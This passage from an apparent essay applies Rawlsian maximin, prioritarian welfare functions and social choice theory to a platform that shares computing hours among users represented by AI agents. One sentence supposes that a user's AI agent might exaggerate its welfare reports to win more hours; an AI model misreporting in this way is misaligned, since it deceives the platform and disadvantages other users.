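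Rawls also measures people's positions by their primary goods instead of their welfare. Primary goods are things people need whatever their plans, including rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He deliberately ignores how much satisfaction people get from them. This matters a lot for Chen, who needs many hours under schedule C to reach the same welfare as Ana. If we counted hours as we count income, Chen might be the best-off user under C. The weakness of primary goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that some people need more of them to live equally well, for instance because they have to pay for medicine.

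Rawls's best-known argument for giving the least advantaged such priority is that people behind the veil would guard against the worst position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies that no sensible person makes decisions this way. In his example, someone must choose between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who followed maximin would have to refuse it, however small the risk.

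This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule for decisions, but Rawls does not propose it as one. As Gibson explains, Rawls recommends it behind the veil because the people there don't know the probabilities, care little about gains above a certain level, and face some outcomes they could not accept. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also separates maximin as a rule for choice from maximin as a standard of fairness, and sets out to defend the standard without relying on the rule.

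One such defence appeals to reciprocity. People produce wealth together, and nobody deserves the talents or family background that let them claim a larger share. Those with less can accept that others have more if the arrangement also improves their own prospects. The better-off depend on everyone's cooperation, which they can expect only on reasonable terms. The argument needs a baseline for measuring who has benefited. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls eventually specified an equal division of income and wealth. If people measured their gains from the unequal holdings they have now, past injustices would affect the result through unequal bargaining power. By analogy, Ana could not complain that she gets 60 units less under C than under A, since A is not the baseline.

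Philosophers still disagree about how much the principle requires. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana think a society must make its least advantaged members as well off as possible in absolute terms. Freeman thinks a society may stop short of that, provided that the least advantaged do as well as they can at whatever level of inequality its citizens choose. If we treat our schedules as institutions, both readings favour C over B, because moving from C to B would raise Ana from 40 to 64 and lower Chen from 40 to 36. But Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana's reading would require a move from C to a schedule worth (60, 50, 45), while Freeman's would only permit it.

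### Levelling down

A platform that only minimised the Gini index would prefer (10, 10, 10) to schedule B, because the index falls from 0.125 to 0. But Ana would lose 54 units, Ben 39 and Chen 26. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Derek Parfit named it in 1991, although Temkin notes that critics of equality had used the argument long before.

Engineers who try to reduce inequality can make everyone worse off without noticing. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for designers of automated systems that share out resources such as electricity and road space, gives an example in which one decision imposes costs of 1 and 2 on two users, and another imposes a cost of 3 on each. The second decision is worse for both users, but it scores better on the Gini index and several other common measures of inequality, including the Jain index. Hall and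 colleagues conclude that these measures may help describe a system, but that a controller that optimises them can choose outcomes that are worse for everyone.

The view that inequality is bad in itself faces a deeper, philosophical objection. People who hold it seem to have to say that a world where everyone is blind is better in at least one respect than a world where only half the population is. Many people find that conclusion abominable, since blinding the sighted would help nobody.

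Temkin accepts the implication but denies that it is damaging. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." In his view, the loss of sight outweighs the gain in equality so heavily that nobody should consider causing it. Other values also have terrible consequences when people pursue them alone. For example, someone who cared only about total utility would torture an innocent person if this brought a tiny benefit to enough others. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, likewise holds that the objection fails against egalitarians who value other things too.

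A critic can still ask how an outcome could be better in any respect if it is better for no one. Temkin replies that we already accept such judgements elsewhere. Suppose saints fare equally well in two outcomes, and sinners fare far better in one of them, better even than the saints. That outcome is worse for nobody, but anyone who believes people should fare as they deserve will find something wrong with it. This answer works for people who share that belief, but a strict welfarist doesn't share it and can still regard levelling down as pointless.

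Another reply, conditional egalitarianism, holds that equality has value only in some circumstances. On one version, equality has no value when it benefits no one, so (10, 10, 10) is in no way better than B. This avoids the objection, but it makes the value of equality depend oddly on tiny differences. Compared with B, a schedule worth (36, 36, 36) would not count as better for being equal, because Chen has 36 in both. If we raised all three numbers by a hundredth of a unit, Chen would gain slightly and the full value of equality would count. Parfit instead proposed giving priority to people who are badly off, without valuing equality at all.

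The pluralist reply is enough for someone choosing a formula. Gini welfare gives (10, 10, 10) a score of 10, compared with 43.4 for B. Levelling down never raises the Gini score, because even the best-off person's welfare has a positive weight. It doesn't improve an outcome under maximin or leximin either, since lowering the people at the top does nothing for those at the bottom.

### Any price for a small gain

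A different problem with maximin is that it can require large losses for a small gain to the worst-off. The move from B to C takes 33 units from Ana and Ben to give Chen 4, and maximin would favor it even if Ana and Ben lost far more. Suppose a platform has a million users at 100 and Chen at 35, and the only alternative is to put everyone at 36. Maximin favors the alternative, although the other users lose 64 million units in total and Chen gains 1. Leximin does too, and it can also require such losses to benefit someone who isn't the worst off. In an example that Gibson discusses, leximin ranks (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2), so one person loses 49 units for another to gain 1.

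Harsanyi gives a medical version. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with it. If we give priority to the worst-off person, the cancer patient gets the drug. Harsanyi thinks common sense and utilitarianism both favor treating the otherwise healthy patient.

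Harsanyi quotes Rawls's response that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and reports that it was never meant for a doctor with two patients. He replies that the case can easily be enlarged. A health service must decide whether to spend its budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill, and its choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi asks how many people would have to be involved before a different moral principle applied.

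This is a decisive reply to the word "macro". But Rawls has a better argument in *A Theory of Justice*, based on how institutions work rather than how many people they cover. He says that when a society can greatly benefit those at the top, there will surely be some way to help those at the bottom as well, for instance through taxes. Choices between a huge loss and a trivial gain should then be rare. That is plausible for income, which governments can move from one person to another, but not for health. It also fails for a platform that shares out computing time but cannot make Ana pay Chen, so the platform would face the choices that Rawls expects to be rare.

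Defenders of maximin can also tell Ana and Ben that nobody has less than 40 under C, while every other schedule on offer leaves someone below 40. Ana has 40 when she complains about C, but Chen would have only 36 when complaining about B. If the worse-off person's complaint always wins, C is right. But I find no comparable reason why the size of a complaint should never matter, and without one, the million-user case counts heavily against using maximin alone.

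Harsanyi himself thought maximin useful as an approximation, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons between people than summing their welfare does. For example, if a study based on maximin recommends a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the best rate is no higher.

### Building the rules into a platform

A platform can apply maximin by solving an optimisation problem with one extra variable, t, which stands for the floor beneath everyone's welfare:

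maximise t, subject to uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ t for every person i, x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ T and every xᵢ ≥ 0

As before, xᵢ is the number of hours for person i and T is the total. Hall and colleagues apply the same idea to solar panels when a crowded grid can't accept all their output. One of their rules minimizes the largest cut that any producer takes.

The platform can find the highest floor by trial and error. It proposes a floor t, asks each agent how many hours its principal needs to reach it, and raises t if there are hours left over. In the earlier square-root example, Ana and Chen share 100 hours, and Ana gets three times as much welfare as Chen from any given number of hours. A floor of 8 requires about 7 hours for Ana and 64 for Chen. A floor of 10 requires about 111 hours in total, which is too many. The highest possible floor is about 9.5, with 10 hours for Ana and 90 for Chen. Maximizing total welfare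 instead gave Ana 90 hours and Chen 10.

For leximin, the platform solves a sequence of these problems. After finding the highest floor, it identifies the people it cannot lift above that floor without pushing someone else below it. It fixes their welfare there, maximises the floor for everyone else, and repeats until everyone's welfare is fixed. This works when the platform can divide the resource finely. Hotel rooms can't be divided, so different assignments may leave different people worst off, and the platform has to compare full lists of people's welfare, sorted from lowest to highest.

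To reduce inequality without maximising the minimum, the platform can subtract a penalty from the mean:

W = mean × (1 − λG)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and λ = 1 gives Gini welfare. On our three schedules, A comes first if λ is below about 0.42, and B comes first above that. But with n people, any λ above n/(n − 1) gives the best-off person a negative weight, so the score rises when that person loses and nobody gains. This limit is 1.5 for three people and close to 1 for a large group. C does not overtake B until λ reaches about 1.55, which is above the limit for three people, so a penalty of this kind can put C first only if it also rewards levelling down.

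A minimum guarantee is simpler. The platform sets a floor in advance and maximises total welfare among the schedules that meet it. With a floor of 30, it rejects A and chooses B, while with a floor of 38 it chooses C. Once people reach the floor, they have no special claim to more, so the platform doesn't have to give up unlimited amounts of total welfare for small gains to them. Freeman notes that Rawls treated a social minimum for basic needs as more fundamental than the difference principle. But someone has to choose the floor, and the platform needs a second rule for weeks when it can't bring everyone up to it.

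Whichever rule it uses, the platform can calculate the price of fairness as a share of the highest possible total:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair outcome) / highest total

Schedule C has a total of 120 out of a possible 168, so it loses 48/168, or about 29%, of the possible total. B loses about 11%. Some researchers instead report the ratio of the possible total to the actual one, which is 1.4 for C. Under maximin, the loss can approach 100%. In the million-user case it is 64%, and it would be higher if the other users had started with more.

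The loss of total welfare also depends on what the platform equalises. When Ana and Chen share 100 hours, equalising their welfare lowers the total by 40% from its maximum, while giving them equal hours lowers it by only about 11%. Egalitarians such as Ronald Dworkin, who want to equalise resources instead of welfare, would therefore give up much less of the total, but they would leave Ana three times as well off as Chen.

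## The prioritarian view: give more weight to gains for the worse off

A prioritarian would also take hours from Ana to help Chen, on the grounds that a gain to Chen matters more because Chen's own life is going badly. The reason is not that Ana has more, and the gain would matter exactly as much if Ana did not exist. As Parfit (1995) puts it in *Equality or Priority?*, the text of his 1991 lecture, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

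Parfit's lecture begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child a welfare of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian picks the suburb, because total welfare is 34 there and 30 in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called this an egalitarian decision. Parfit suspects that equality was not Nagel's real reason, since the child's need would be just as urgent without a healthy sibling.

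Derek Parfit compares the view to the effect of altitude on breathing. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, prioritarians look at each person's absolute level of welfare and ignore how it compares with anyone else's.

Prioritarians avoid the levelling-down objection. If Ana falls to Chen's level and Chen gains nothing, they see only a loss. But they can still prefer equal outcomes to unequal ones with a higher total. Parfit imagines two equally large populations on either side of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it. Either one population is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Inequality can't cause envy or domination here, because neither population knows that the other exists. To prefer the second state, an egalitarian has to say that inequality between strangers is bad in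 itself, while a prioritarian can say that the people at 100 are worse off than they might have been and that gains to them count for more.

### Money and welfare

Utilitarians often favour giving money to the poor because an extra pound usually adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. Parfit applies a similar idea to welfare itself, arguing that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance" just as resources have diminishing marginal utility. The claim about resources is a generalisation, and Chen, who gets little from each hour of computing time, is an exception. Parfit's claim about utility is a moral principle, so facts about how people use resources can't produce exceptions to it.

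The two effects can combine. Suppose welfare is the square root of income and Ben earns four times as much as Chen. Ben then has twice Chen's welfare, and another dollar adds half as much to Ben's welfare as to Chen's. A utilitarian therefore counts a dollar for Chen as worth two for Ben. A prioritarian who also halves the weight of a unit of welfare when its recipient is twice as well off counts Chen's dollar as worth four for Ben.

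Some philosophers doubt that the second discount is real. They argue that if we apply the prioritarian's curve to welfare and call the result "welfare", the prioritarian becomes a utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) replies that a measure of welfare has to be plausible on its own, before anyone uses it to rank outcomes morally. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, adds that the objection would prove too much, since egalitarians could no longer disagree with utilitarians either. These replies work if a platform has independent evidence of how well its users' lives are going. If it only knows which gambles they accept, it will struggle to tell prioritarianism from utilitarianism.

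### Five axioms

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has done much to turn the priority view into a method for judging policies. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's 2012 book, calls him "a grandmaster of the moral evaluation of public policy", which is generous from one of the view's leading critics. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, characterise the method by five axioms:

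- **Pareto:** Every Pareto improvement leads to a better outcome.
- **Anonymity:** Only the pattern of welfare matters, so (100, 64, 4) is exactly as good as (4, 64, 100).
- **Pigou–Dalton:** A transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that it affects nobody else.
- **Separability:** As with utilitarian sums, people who fare equally well in both outcomes do not affect the ranking.
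- **Continuity:** If one outcome is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change in people's welfare.

The third axiom is named after the economists Pigou and Hugh Dalton. The transfer must be "non-leaky", meaning the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, and "non-rank-switching", meaning the recipient does not end up better off than the giver (Adler, 2013, *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*).

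Any ranking that satisfies all five must apply the same function to each person's welfare and add up the results. Like the square root, this function must always rise but keep getting flatter.

Utilitarians reject Pigou–Dalton. If a platform starts from schedule B and transfers 4 units of welfare from Ana to Chen, the result is (60, 49, 40). The total is still 149, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Adler argues that the transfer is an improvement by comparing people's claims. Ana and Chen each have a claim to the schedule that is better for them, and the same amount is at stake for each. If welfare levels affect the strength of a claim at all, Chen, who is worse off, must have the stronger one. A utilitarian will reply that they don't affect it, so the argument is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for resolving it.

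Separability rules out the Gini welfare function. Suppose a swap of hours would raise Chen's welfare from 50 to 54, lower Ana's from 100 to 85 and leave Ben's unchanged. Gini welfare rises if Ben is at 70 and falls if he is at 10, because Ben's level affects Chen's rank and so the weight on Chen's gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example and raises the question of why people unaffected by a choice should have any bearing on it. Parfit made the same point about the decision to have children, which surely doesn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

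Temkin objects with a case in which space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. The planet's inhabitants are equally well off in two versions of the case, but in the first they are better off than everyone else in the universe and in the second they are worse off. Temkin thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to divert it in the second version. Prioritarians answer that the benefit is worth the same in both, and that the first seems different because we regret that the asteroid can't reach somebody needier. I find that answer convincing for distant planets, but less so for three users of one platform, who may reasonably expect it to treat them alike.

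Continuity excludes leximin, which can require unlimited losses to better-off people for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. A prioritarian gives the worst-off person's gain extra weight but lets large enough gains to other people outweigh it.

### The priority parameter

The axioms leave the exact curve open. The most popular choice is a family of curves named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

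W = [u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

When γ is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so we use logarithms:

W = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ

The priority parameter is γ (gamma). At γ = 0 the function is the utilitarian sum, and as γ grows without limit its ranking approaches leximin. A small gain in welfare for someone at level u adds u^(−γ) to the score per unit. If Chen is half as well off as Ana, a small gain for Chen therefore counts 2^γ times as much as an equal gain for Ana.

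Scores for different values of γ are on different scales, so the table below converts each schedule's score into the level of welfare that would be just as good if all three users had it. At γ = 1, for example, schedule A is as good as a schedule that gives each user a welfare of 29.5.

| γ | Weight on someone half as well off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **56** | 49.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 44.4 | **49** | 40 |
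| 1 | 2 | 29.5 | **48.3** | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.9 | **47.0** | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.3 | **43.6** | 40 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 4.5 | 39.99 | **40** |

The choice moves from A to B when γ reaches about 0.32, a mild degree of priority. It moves from B to C only when γ reaches about 11, where one unit for a person at 20 counts as much as 2,048 units for a person at 40. Maximin also chooses C, so it is an extreme case of priority. Someone who can't decide between a γ of 0.5 and a γ of 5 can still choose B with confidence.

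The exact value of γ matters more when the platform can divide hours finely. In the earlier example where Ana and Chen share 100 hours and Ana benefits three times as much from them, her share is 90 hours at γ = 0, about 68 at 0.5, 50 at 1, about 32 at 2, and close to 10 when γ is very large. The split is equal at γ = 1 because, with logarithms, Ana's threefold advantage adds the same constant to the total however many hours she gets, so it doesn't affect which split is best.

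The platform can find these divisions with the utilitarian procedure of announcing a threshold, except that each agent now multiplies the welfare from another hour by u^(−γ). Because the function is separable, an agent only has to know how well off its own principal is.

### How much priority?

Parfit admits that his view leaves open how much priority to give the worse off, and that we "must simply use our judgement". Critics call this arbitrary. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Adler and Treich quote, dismissed the view as an "ad hoc ethical principle".

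One way to choose γ is to ask the leaky-bucket question, which the economist Arthur Okun made famous. If you carried money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, how much could you lose before the transfer stopped being worthwhile? We can ask the same about welfare. If the giver is twice as well off as the recipient, a small transfer is worthwhile at γ = 0.5 as long as no more than 29% is lost. The limit is 50% at γ = 1 and 75% at γ = 2. Conversely, someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% has a γ of about 1.3.

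People's answers vary widely. When Yoram Amiel, John Creedy and Stan Hurn put leaky-bucket questions about income to students in the 1990s, typical answers implied values well below 0.5. A 2017 survey of the English public about health, by Matthew Robson and colleagues, produced a median close to 11.

Part of this gap comes from what the surveys measured. The health survey's value implies that a gain to the poorest fifth of the population counts six or seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. That preference is strong but not extreme. Expressing it takes a γ of 11 because the two groups differ so little, with the richest fifth having only about 20% more years of healthy life. In schedule A, where Ana has 25 times Chen's welfare, the same γ would make a one-unit gain for Chen count more than two quadrillion times as much as a one-unit gain for Ana. So a platform should not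 copy a value of γ from a study that used a different scale.

Another problem with questions about income is that the answers combine the two discounts we separated earlier. Suppose someone would accept losing three quarters of the money in a transfer to a recipient who earns a quarter as much as the giver. They may be a prioritarian with a γ of 1 who thinks welfare is the square root of income, or a utilitarian (γ = 0) who thinks welfare is the logarithm of income.

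Published government figures don't show how much priority to give the worse off either. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising public spending uses a value of 1.3, and American federal guidance from 2023, since withdrawn, used 1.4. Both values measure how quickly the welfare gained from extra income shrinks as people get richer, so a utilitarian can accept either one without giving priority to anyone.

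We can also set γ by checking what it implies in cases where we have a firm opinion, and Nagel's family is a good test. At γ = 1, a prioritarian still moves to the suburb, because the sum of logarithms ranks outcomes by their product, and 25 × 9 is more than 20 × 10. The city wins only when γ exceeds about 1.9, which means giving nearly four times as much weight to a gain for someone half as well off. If Parfit's numbers are right, many people who share Nagel's reaction probably don't realise that it commits them to giving the worse off that much priority.

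Such values have severe consequences in other cases. Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, present a series of dilemmas for broadly prioritarian theories, and say that a popular family of egalitarian views faces even more forceful ones. The formula can produce this kind of problem. At γ = 2, each person contributes −1/u to the score. Suppose everyone is at 40, and a policy would lower half of them to 20 and raise the other half. Each loser's contribution would fall by 1/40, while each winner's would rise by less than 1/40, however much welfare they gained. So no gain to the winners could justify the policy. At γ = 1, raising them to 80 would be enough to break even.

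A prioritarian therefore has to choose between a γ of 1 or less, which avoids this ceiling but favors moving Nagel's family to the suburb, and a γ of 2, which favors the city but imposes the ceiling. I would keep γ near 1 and accept the suburb, partly because Parfit warns that his numbers suggest more precision than welfare has.

Utilitarians face the same charge of arbitrariness, because they set γ at zero and need a reason for that too. Someone who penalises inequality also has to choose the size of the penalty. The charge is weak when the same option is best at every value of γ that people seriously defend, and B is best at most of them. It is stronger when the platform divides hours, because Ana's share falls by more than half between γ = 0.5 and γ = 2. A platform that uses the function should publish γ and report how much the result would change at other values.

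### The need for a zero

The function also needs a meaningful zero of welfare, which utilitarianism and maximin don't need. If we add 100 to every number in our example, the schedules become (200, 164, 104), (164, 149, 136) and (140, 140, 140). Each person's gains and losses from switching schedules are the same as before. The utilitarian still picks A and maximin still picks C, but at γ = 1 the prioritarian switches from B to A. Under A, Chen's welfare was one twenty-fifth of Ana's and is now more than half of it, so the function gives Chen's gains much less extra weight.

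Multiplying every welfare number by 10 does not change the ranking an Atkinson function gives, because the ratios stay the same. Adler and Treich use this as an argument for the Atkinson family. Two scales that agree on welfare levels, differences and ratios seem to contain the same information, so they should produce the same ranking, and only the Atkinson family of prioritarian functions guarantees this.

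A drawback of the formula is that someone has to decide what kind of life scores zero, which Adler and Treich call a critical normative question. For any positive γ, the weight on a further gain to a person rises without limit as their welfare approaches zero. At γ = 1 or above, a schedule that leaves one user at exactly zero scores minus infinity, and the formula generally breaks down for welfare below zero. So zero should represent a condition bad enough to justify almost absolute priority. For a platform that sells computing time, "received no hours this week" is clearly the wrong choice, because a wealthy user who missed one slot would then take priority over everyone else.

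In *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, Lumer prefers exponential functions. A common version scores each person at −e^(−ku), where u is the person's welfare and k sets the degree of priority. Adding 100 to everyone's welfare multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and the platform doesn't need a zero. However, changing the units can alter the ranking unless we adjust k to match. Priority also depends on the absolute gap between people, so someone at 5 gets the same priority over someone at 15 as someone at 1,005 gets over someone at 1,015. That seems wrong to me if the first pair is close to destitution and the second is flourishing, so I would rather choose a zero and defend it.

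### When only one person is affected

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009) objects that prioritarians are wrong about choices that affect only one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her well-being at 4 if her impairment is severe and at 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave it at 2 if her impairment is severe and at 10 if it is slight.

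Anandi's average welfare is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second, so the second looks better for her. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots of her possible welfare levels gets 2.32 for the first and 2.29 for the second, and picks the first. Nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see what entitles the prioritarian to overrule the choice that is best for Anandi.

Now suppose that Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and that we can raise either Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. It is natural to favour Bernard, because Chimwala's larger gain does nothing for him, whereas Anandi's possible loss comes with a possible gain for Anandi herself. The prioritarian calculation is identical in both cases, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarianism ignores the separateness of persons, which was Rawls's complaint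 against utilitarians.

A prioritarian might reply that the average is the wrong guide to what is good for Anandi. If people are right to be as cautious about their own welfare as the prioritarian's curve implies, the first treatment is better for her and the conflict disappears. But that match would be a convenient coincidence unless the prioritarian derived the curve from people's caution. Other prioritarians restrict the priority view to conflicts between people, or apply the curve to each person's average prospects instead of their final welfare. Either change gives Anandi the second treatment. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) goes further, arguing that priority for the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons and that the objection rests on an intuition that isn't decisive.

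Parfit argues against treating cases with one person differently from cases with two. Suppose that one of Tom and Ted has a well-being level of 10 and the other has 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse-off one. We can't find out which it is, but we can raise whoever is worse off to 20 or whoever is better off to 91. Helping the better-off one gives each of them a slightly higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, but Otsuka agrees that we should help the worse-off one. If only Tom is involved, he faces the same possible outcomes with the same chances. Parfit asks why Tom, if he turned out to be at 10 and we hadn't helped him, could complain in the two-person case but not in the one-person case.

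One possible answer is that somebody was certain to be badly off in the first case but only might be in the second. Parfit replies that certainty can't make this difference. If we should save ten lives instead of five when both rescues are sure to work, we should also prefer an even chance of saving ten to an even chance of saving five.

Parfit's argument makes it hard to hold that priority matters when choosing between Tom and Ted but not when only Tom is affected. But he stipulates that we can't ask either of them what they want. Anandi's case is persuasive largely because we imagine that she could tell us which risk she prefers and that we would overrule her. An AI agent that books a treatment or a computing slot can usually ask its principal. When nobody else is affected, the agent should follow the answer, even if a prioritarian would have chosen differently.

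## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Every calculation so far has assumed that a welfare of 40 means the same for Chen as it does for Ana. Suppose instead that Chen's AI agent reports on a scale ten times larger, so the platform receives 40, 360 and 400 for Chen in place of 4, 36 and 40. The agent may be exaggerating to win more hours, or its developer may simply have chosen different units. Either way, nothing about Chen's week has changed. But if the platform takes the new numbers at face value, two of its rules give different answers:

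| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 40 | 204 | 40 | 256,000 |
| B | 64 | 49 | 360 | 473 | **49** | **1,128,960** |
| C | 40 | 40 | 400 | **480** | 40 | 640,000 |

Changing the units moves the sum's top-ranked schedule from A to C and maximin's from C to B. The product of the three numbers, shown in the last column, ranks B first on both scales, because the new units make it ten times larger under every schedule. Economists call a version of this rule the Nash product. It is a serious rival to the utilitarian, egalitarian and prioritarian functions when nobody can say how one person's welfare compares with another's.

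### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

Many economists have thought that one person's gain can never be compared with another's. Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Economists then tried to judge outcomes using only each person's own ranking of them. Kenneth Arrow agreed with Robbins, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). His impossibility theorem of 1951 showed how little can be concluded from individual rankings alone.

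The theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

1. The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
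4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, breaks the first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each want as many hours as possible, and the options give them, in that order, X (50, 30, 20), Y (20, 50, 30) or Z (30, 20, 50). Y beats X by two votes to one, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, so no option beats both of the others.

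The Borda count avoids such cycles by giving an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it. But it breaks the independence condition, because an option's points depend on which other options are on the list. It is also a poor guide to welfare. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives the example of three selfish people dividing a cake. In every division on offer, one person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda count always favours giving the poorest person less, because two people gain and only one loses.

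In 1970 Sen showed that richer information about each person separately doesn't help. Suppose Ana rates A at 100 and B at 64 on her own scale, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. With another zero and unit, her ratings could equally be 1 and 0, so the platform can learn from them only that she prefers A. To learn whether her preference is strong, it would have to compare the gap between A and B with another gap, such as the one between B and C, but under independence it can't consider C.

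Comparisons between people make it possible to meet all of Arrow's other conditions, using either maximin or the utilitarian sum. The platform can use maximin if it can tell who is worst off under each schedule, and whether that person is worse off than the worst-off person under another. It can use the utilitarian sum if it can compare people's gains and losses.

### What each kind of comparison permits

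Theorists have since worked out which welfare functions are possible with each kind of comparison. They ask which changes to the numbers should leave the ranking the same. If Chen's units are arbitrary, for instance, multiplying Chen's numbers by ten should not change the ranking, so we can rule out any function whose ranking does change. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results for engineers. The table applies them to our schedules, assuming Pareto, independence and continuity.

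| What the platform can compare | Changes that must not matter | Functions that remain | Choice in our example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same rising curve for everyone | Maximin, with an added equity condition | C |
| Differences only | A new shared unit, and a new zero for each person | Weighted sums | A, if weights are equal |
| Levels and differences | A new unit and zero, both shared | The mean, adjusted for inequality | A, B or C |
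| Neither | A new unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship, or the Nash product if there is a fallback | B, if every fallback is 0 |

With levels only, the platform knows who is worse off than whom but not by how much. It could replace everyone's welfare by its square root without losing any of this information. The sum fails the test, because taking square roots moves its choice from A to B. The minimum passes, since the same person is still worst off. But the maximum and the median pass as well, so the information alone doesn't favour the worst-off. Hall and colleagues add an equity condition, a weaker version of the Pigou–Dalton axiom, under which a transfer to a worse-off person must never make things worse. Among functions that score a single position, only maximin satisfies this. (Leximin also needs only levels, but it violates continuity.)

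If the platform can compare only differences in welfare, it might know that an hour helps Ana twice as much as Chen without knowing which of them has the better life. An illness might, for example, lower Chen's welfare by the same unknown amount under every schedule. If we add 100 to all of Chen's numbers, every sum rises by 100 and A stays first, but the maximin choice changes from C to A because the minimums become 64, 49 and 40.

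A platform that can compare both levels and differences has many more functions to choose from. They all have the form

W = mean + g(u₁ − mean, …, uₙ − mean)

where g is an adjustment for inequality that doubles when all the gaps double. The Gini function belongs to this family. So does a mixture of the mean and the minimum, which gives a weight of w to the minimum and 1 − w to the mean. The mixture chooses A if w is below about 0.17, C if it is above about 0.71, and B in between. At this level of knowledge, then, the facts no longer narrow the choice, and the platform has to decide how much inequality matters.

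If the platform can compare neither levels nor differences of welfare between people, the only functions left are those that follow one person's numbers and ignore everyone else's. If we also require the function to treat people alike, no function is left.

### Rough comparisons

Robbins's doubts apply most strongly to exact comparisons of mental states, which a platform rarely needs. Sen points out that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't place everyone's utility on one scale. Sen also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own.

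*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) turns this idea into a rule that ranks one change above another only if its total gain is larger on every utility scale that fits the comparisons we can make. Suppose the platform is sure only that a unit on Chen's original scale is worth between two and eight units on Ana's and Ben's. Schedule B has the highest total throughout that range. If the range is one to three, the platform can't rank A against B, but it can reject C because B's total is always higher than C's.

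Pivato adds that rejecting all comparisons would make even private decisions impossible. Someone who saves for old age compares the welfare of two quite different states of mind, although both belong to the same person.

Comparisons can also use measures other than feelings. Sen warns that people in lasting poverty may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction can hide how deprived they are. He prefers to compare what people are able to do and be. A platform could compare deadlines missed or income lost, which are easier to check than satisfaction, though it would have to defend its choice of measure.

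### Where the prioritarian function fits

The prioritarian functions fall outside the table's four cases and generally need more information than any of them. As we saw earlier, even when everyone shares a scale, adding 100 to all the numbers can change which option an Atkinson function ranks highest. So the platform needs a meaningful zero as well as a way to compare people's levels and differences.

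The exception is γ = 1, where the function ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare. If each person's zero is meaningful, the platform can let everyone use their own units. As Baccelli (2022) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, a scale with a fixed zero gives us ratios, and ratios don't depend on units. Moving from A to B multiplies Chen's welfare by nine, whether the numbers are 4 and 36 or 40 and 360. It multiplies Ana's by 0.64 and Ben's by about 0.77. The product of the three ratios is about 4.4, which is more than 1, so the function ranks B above A.

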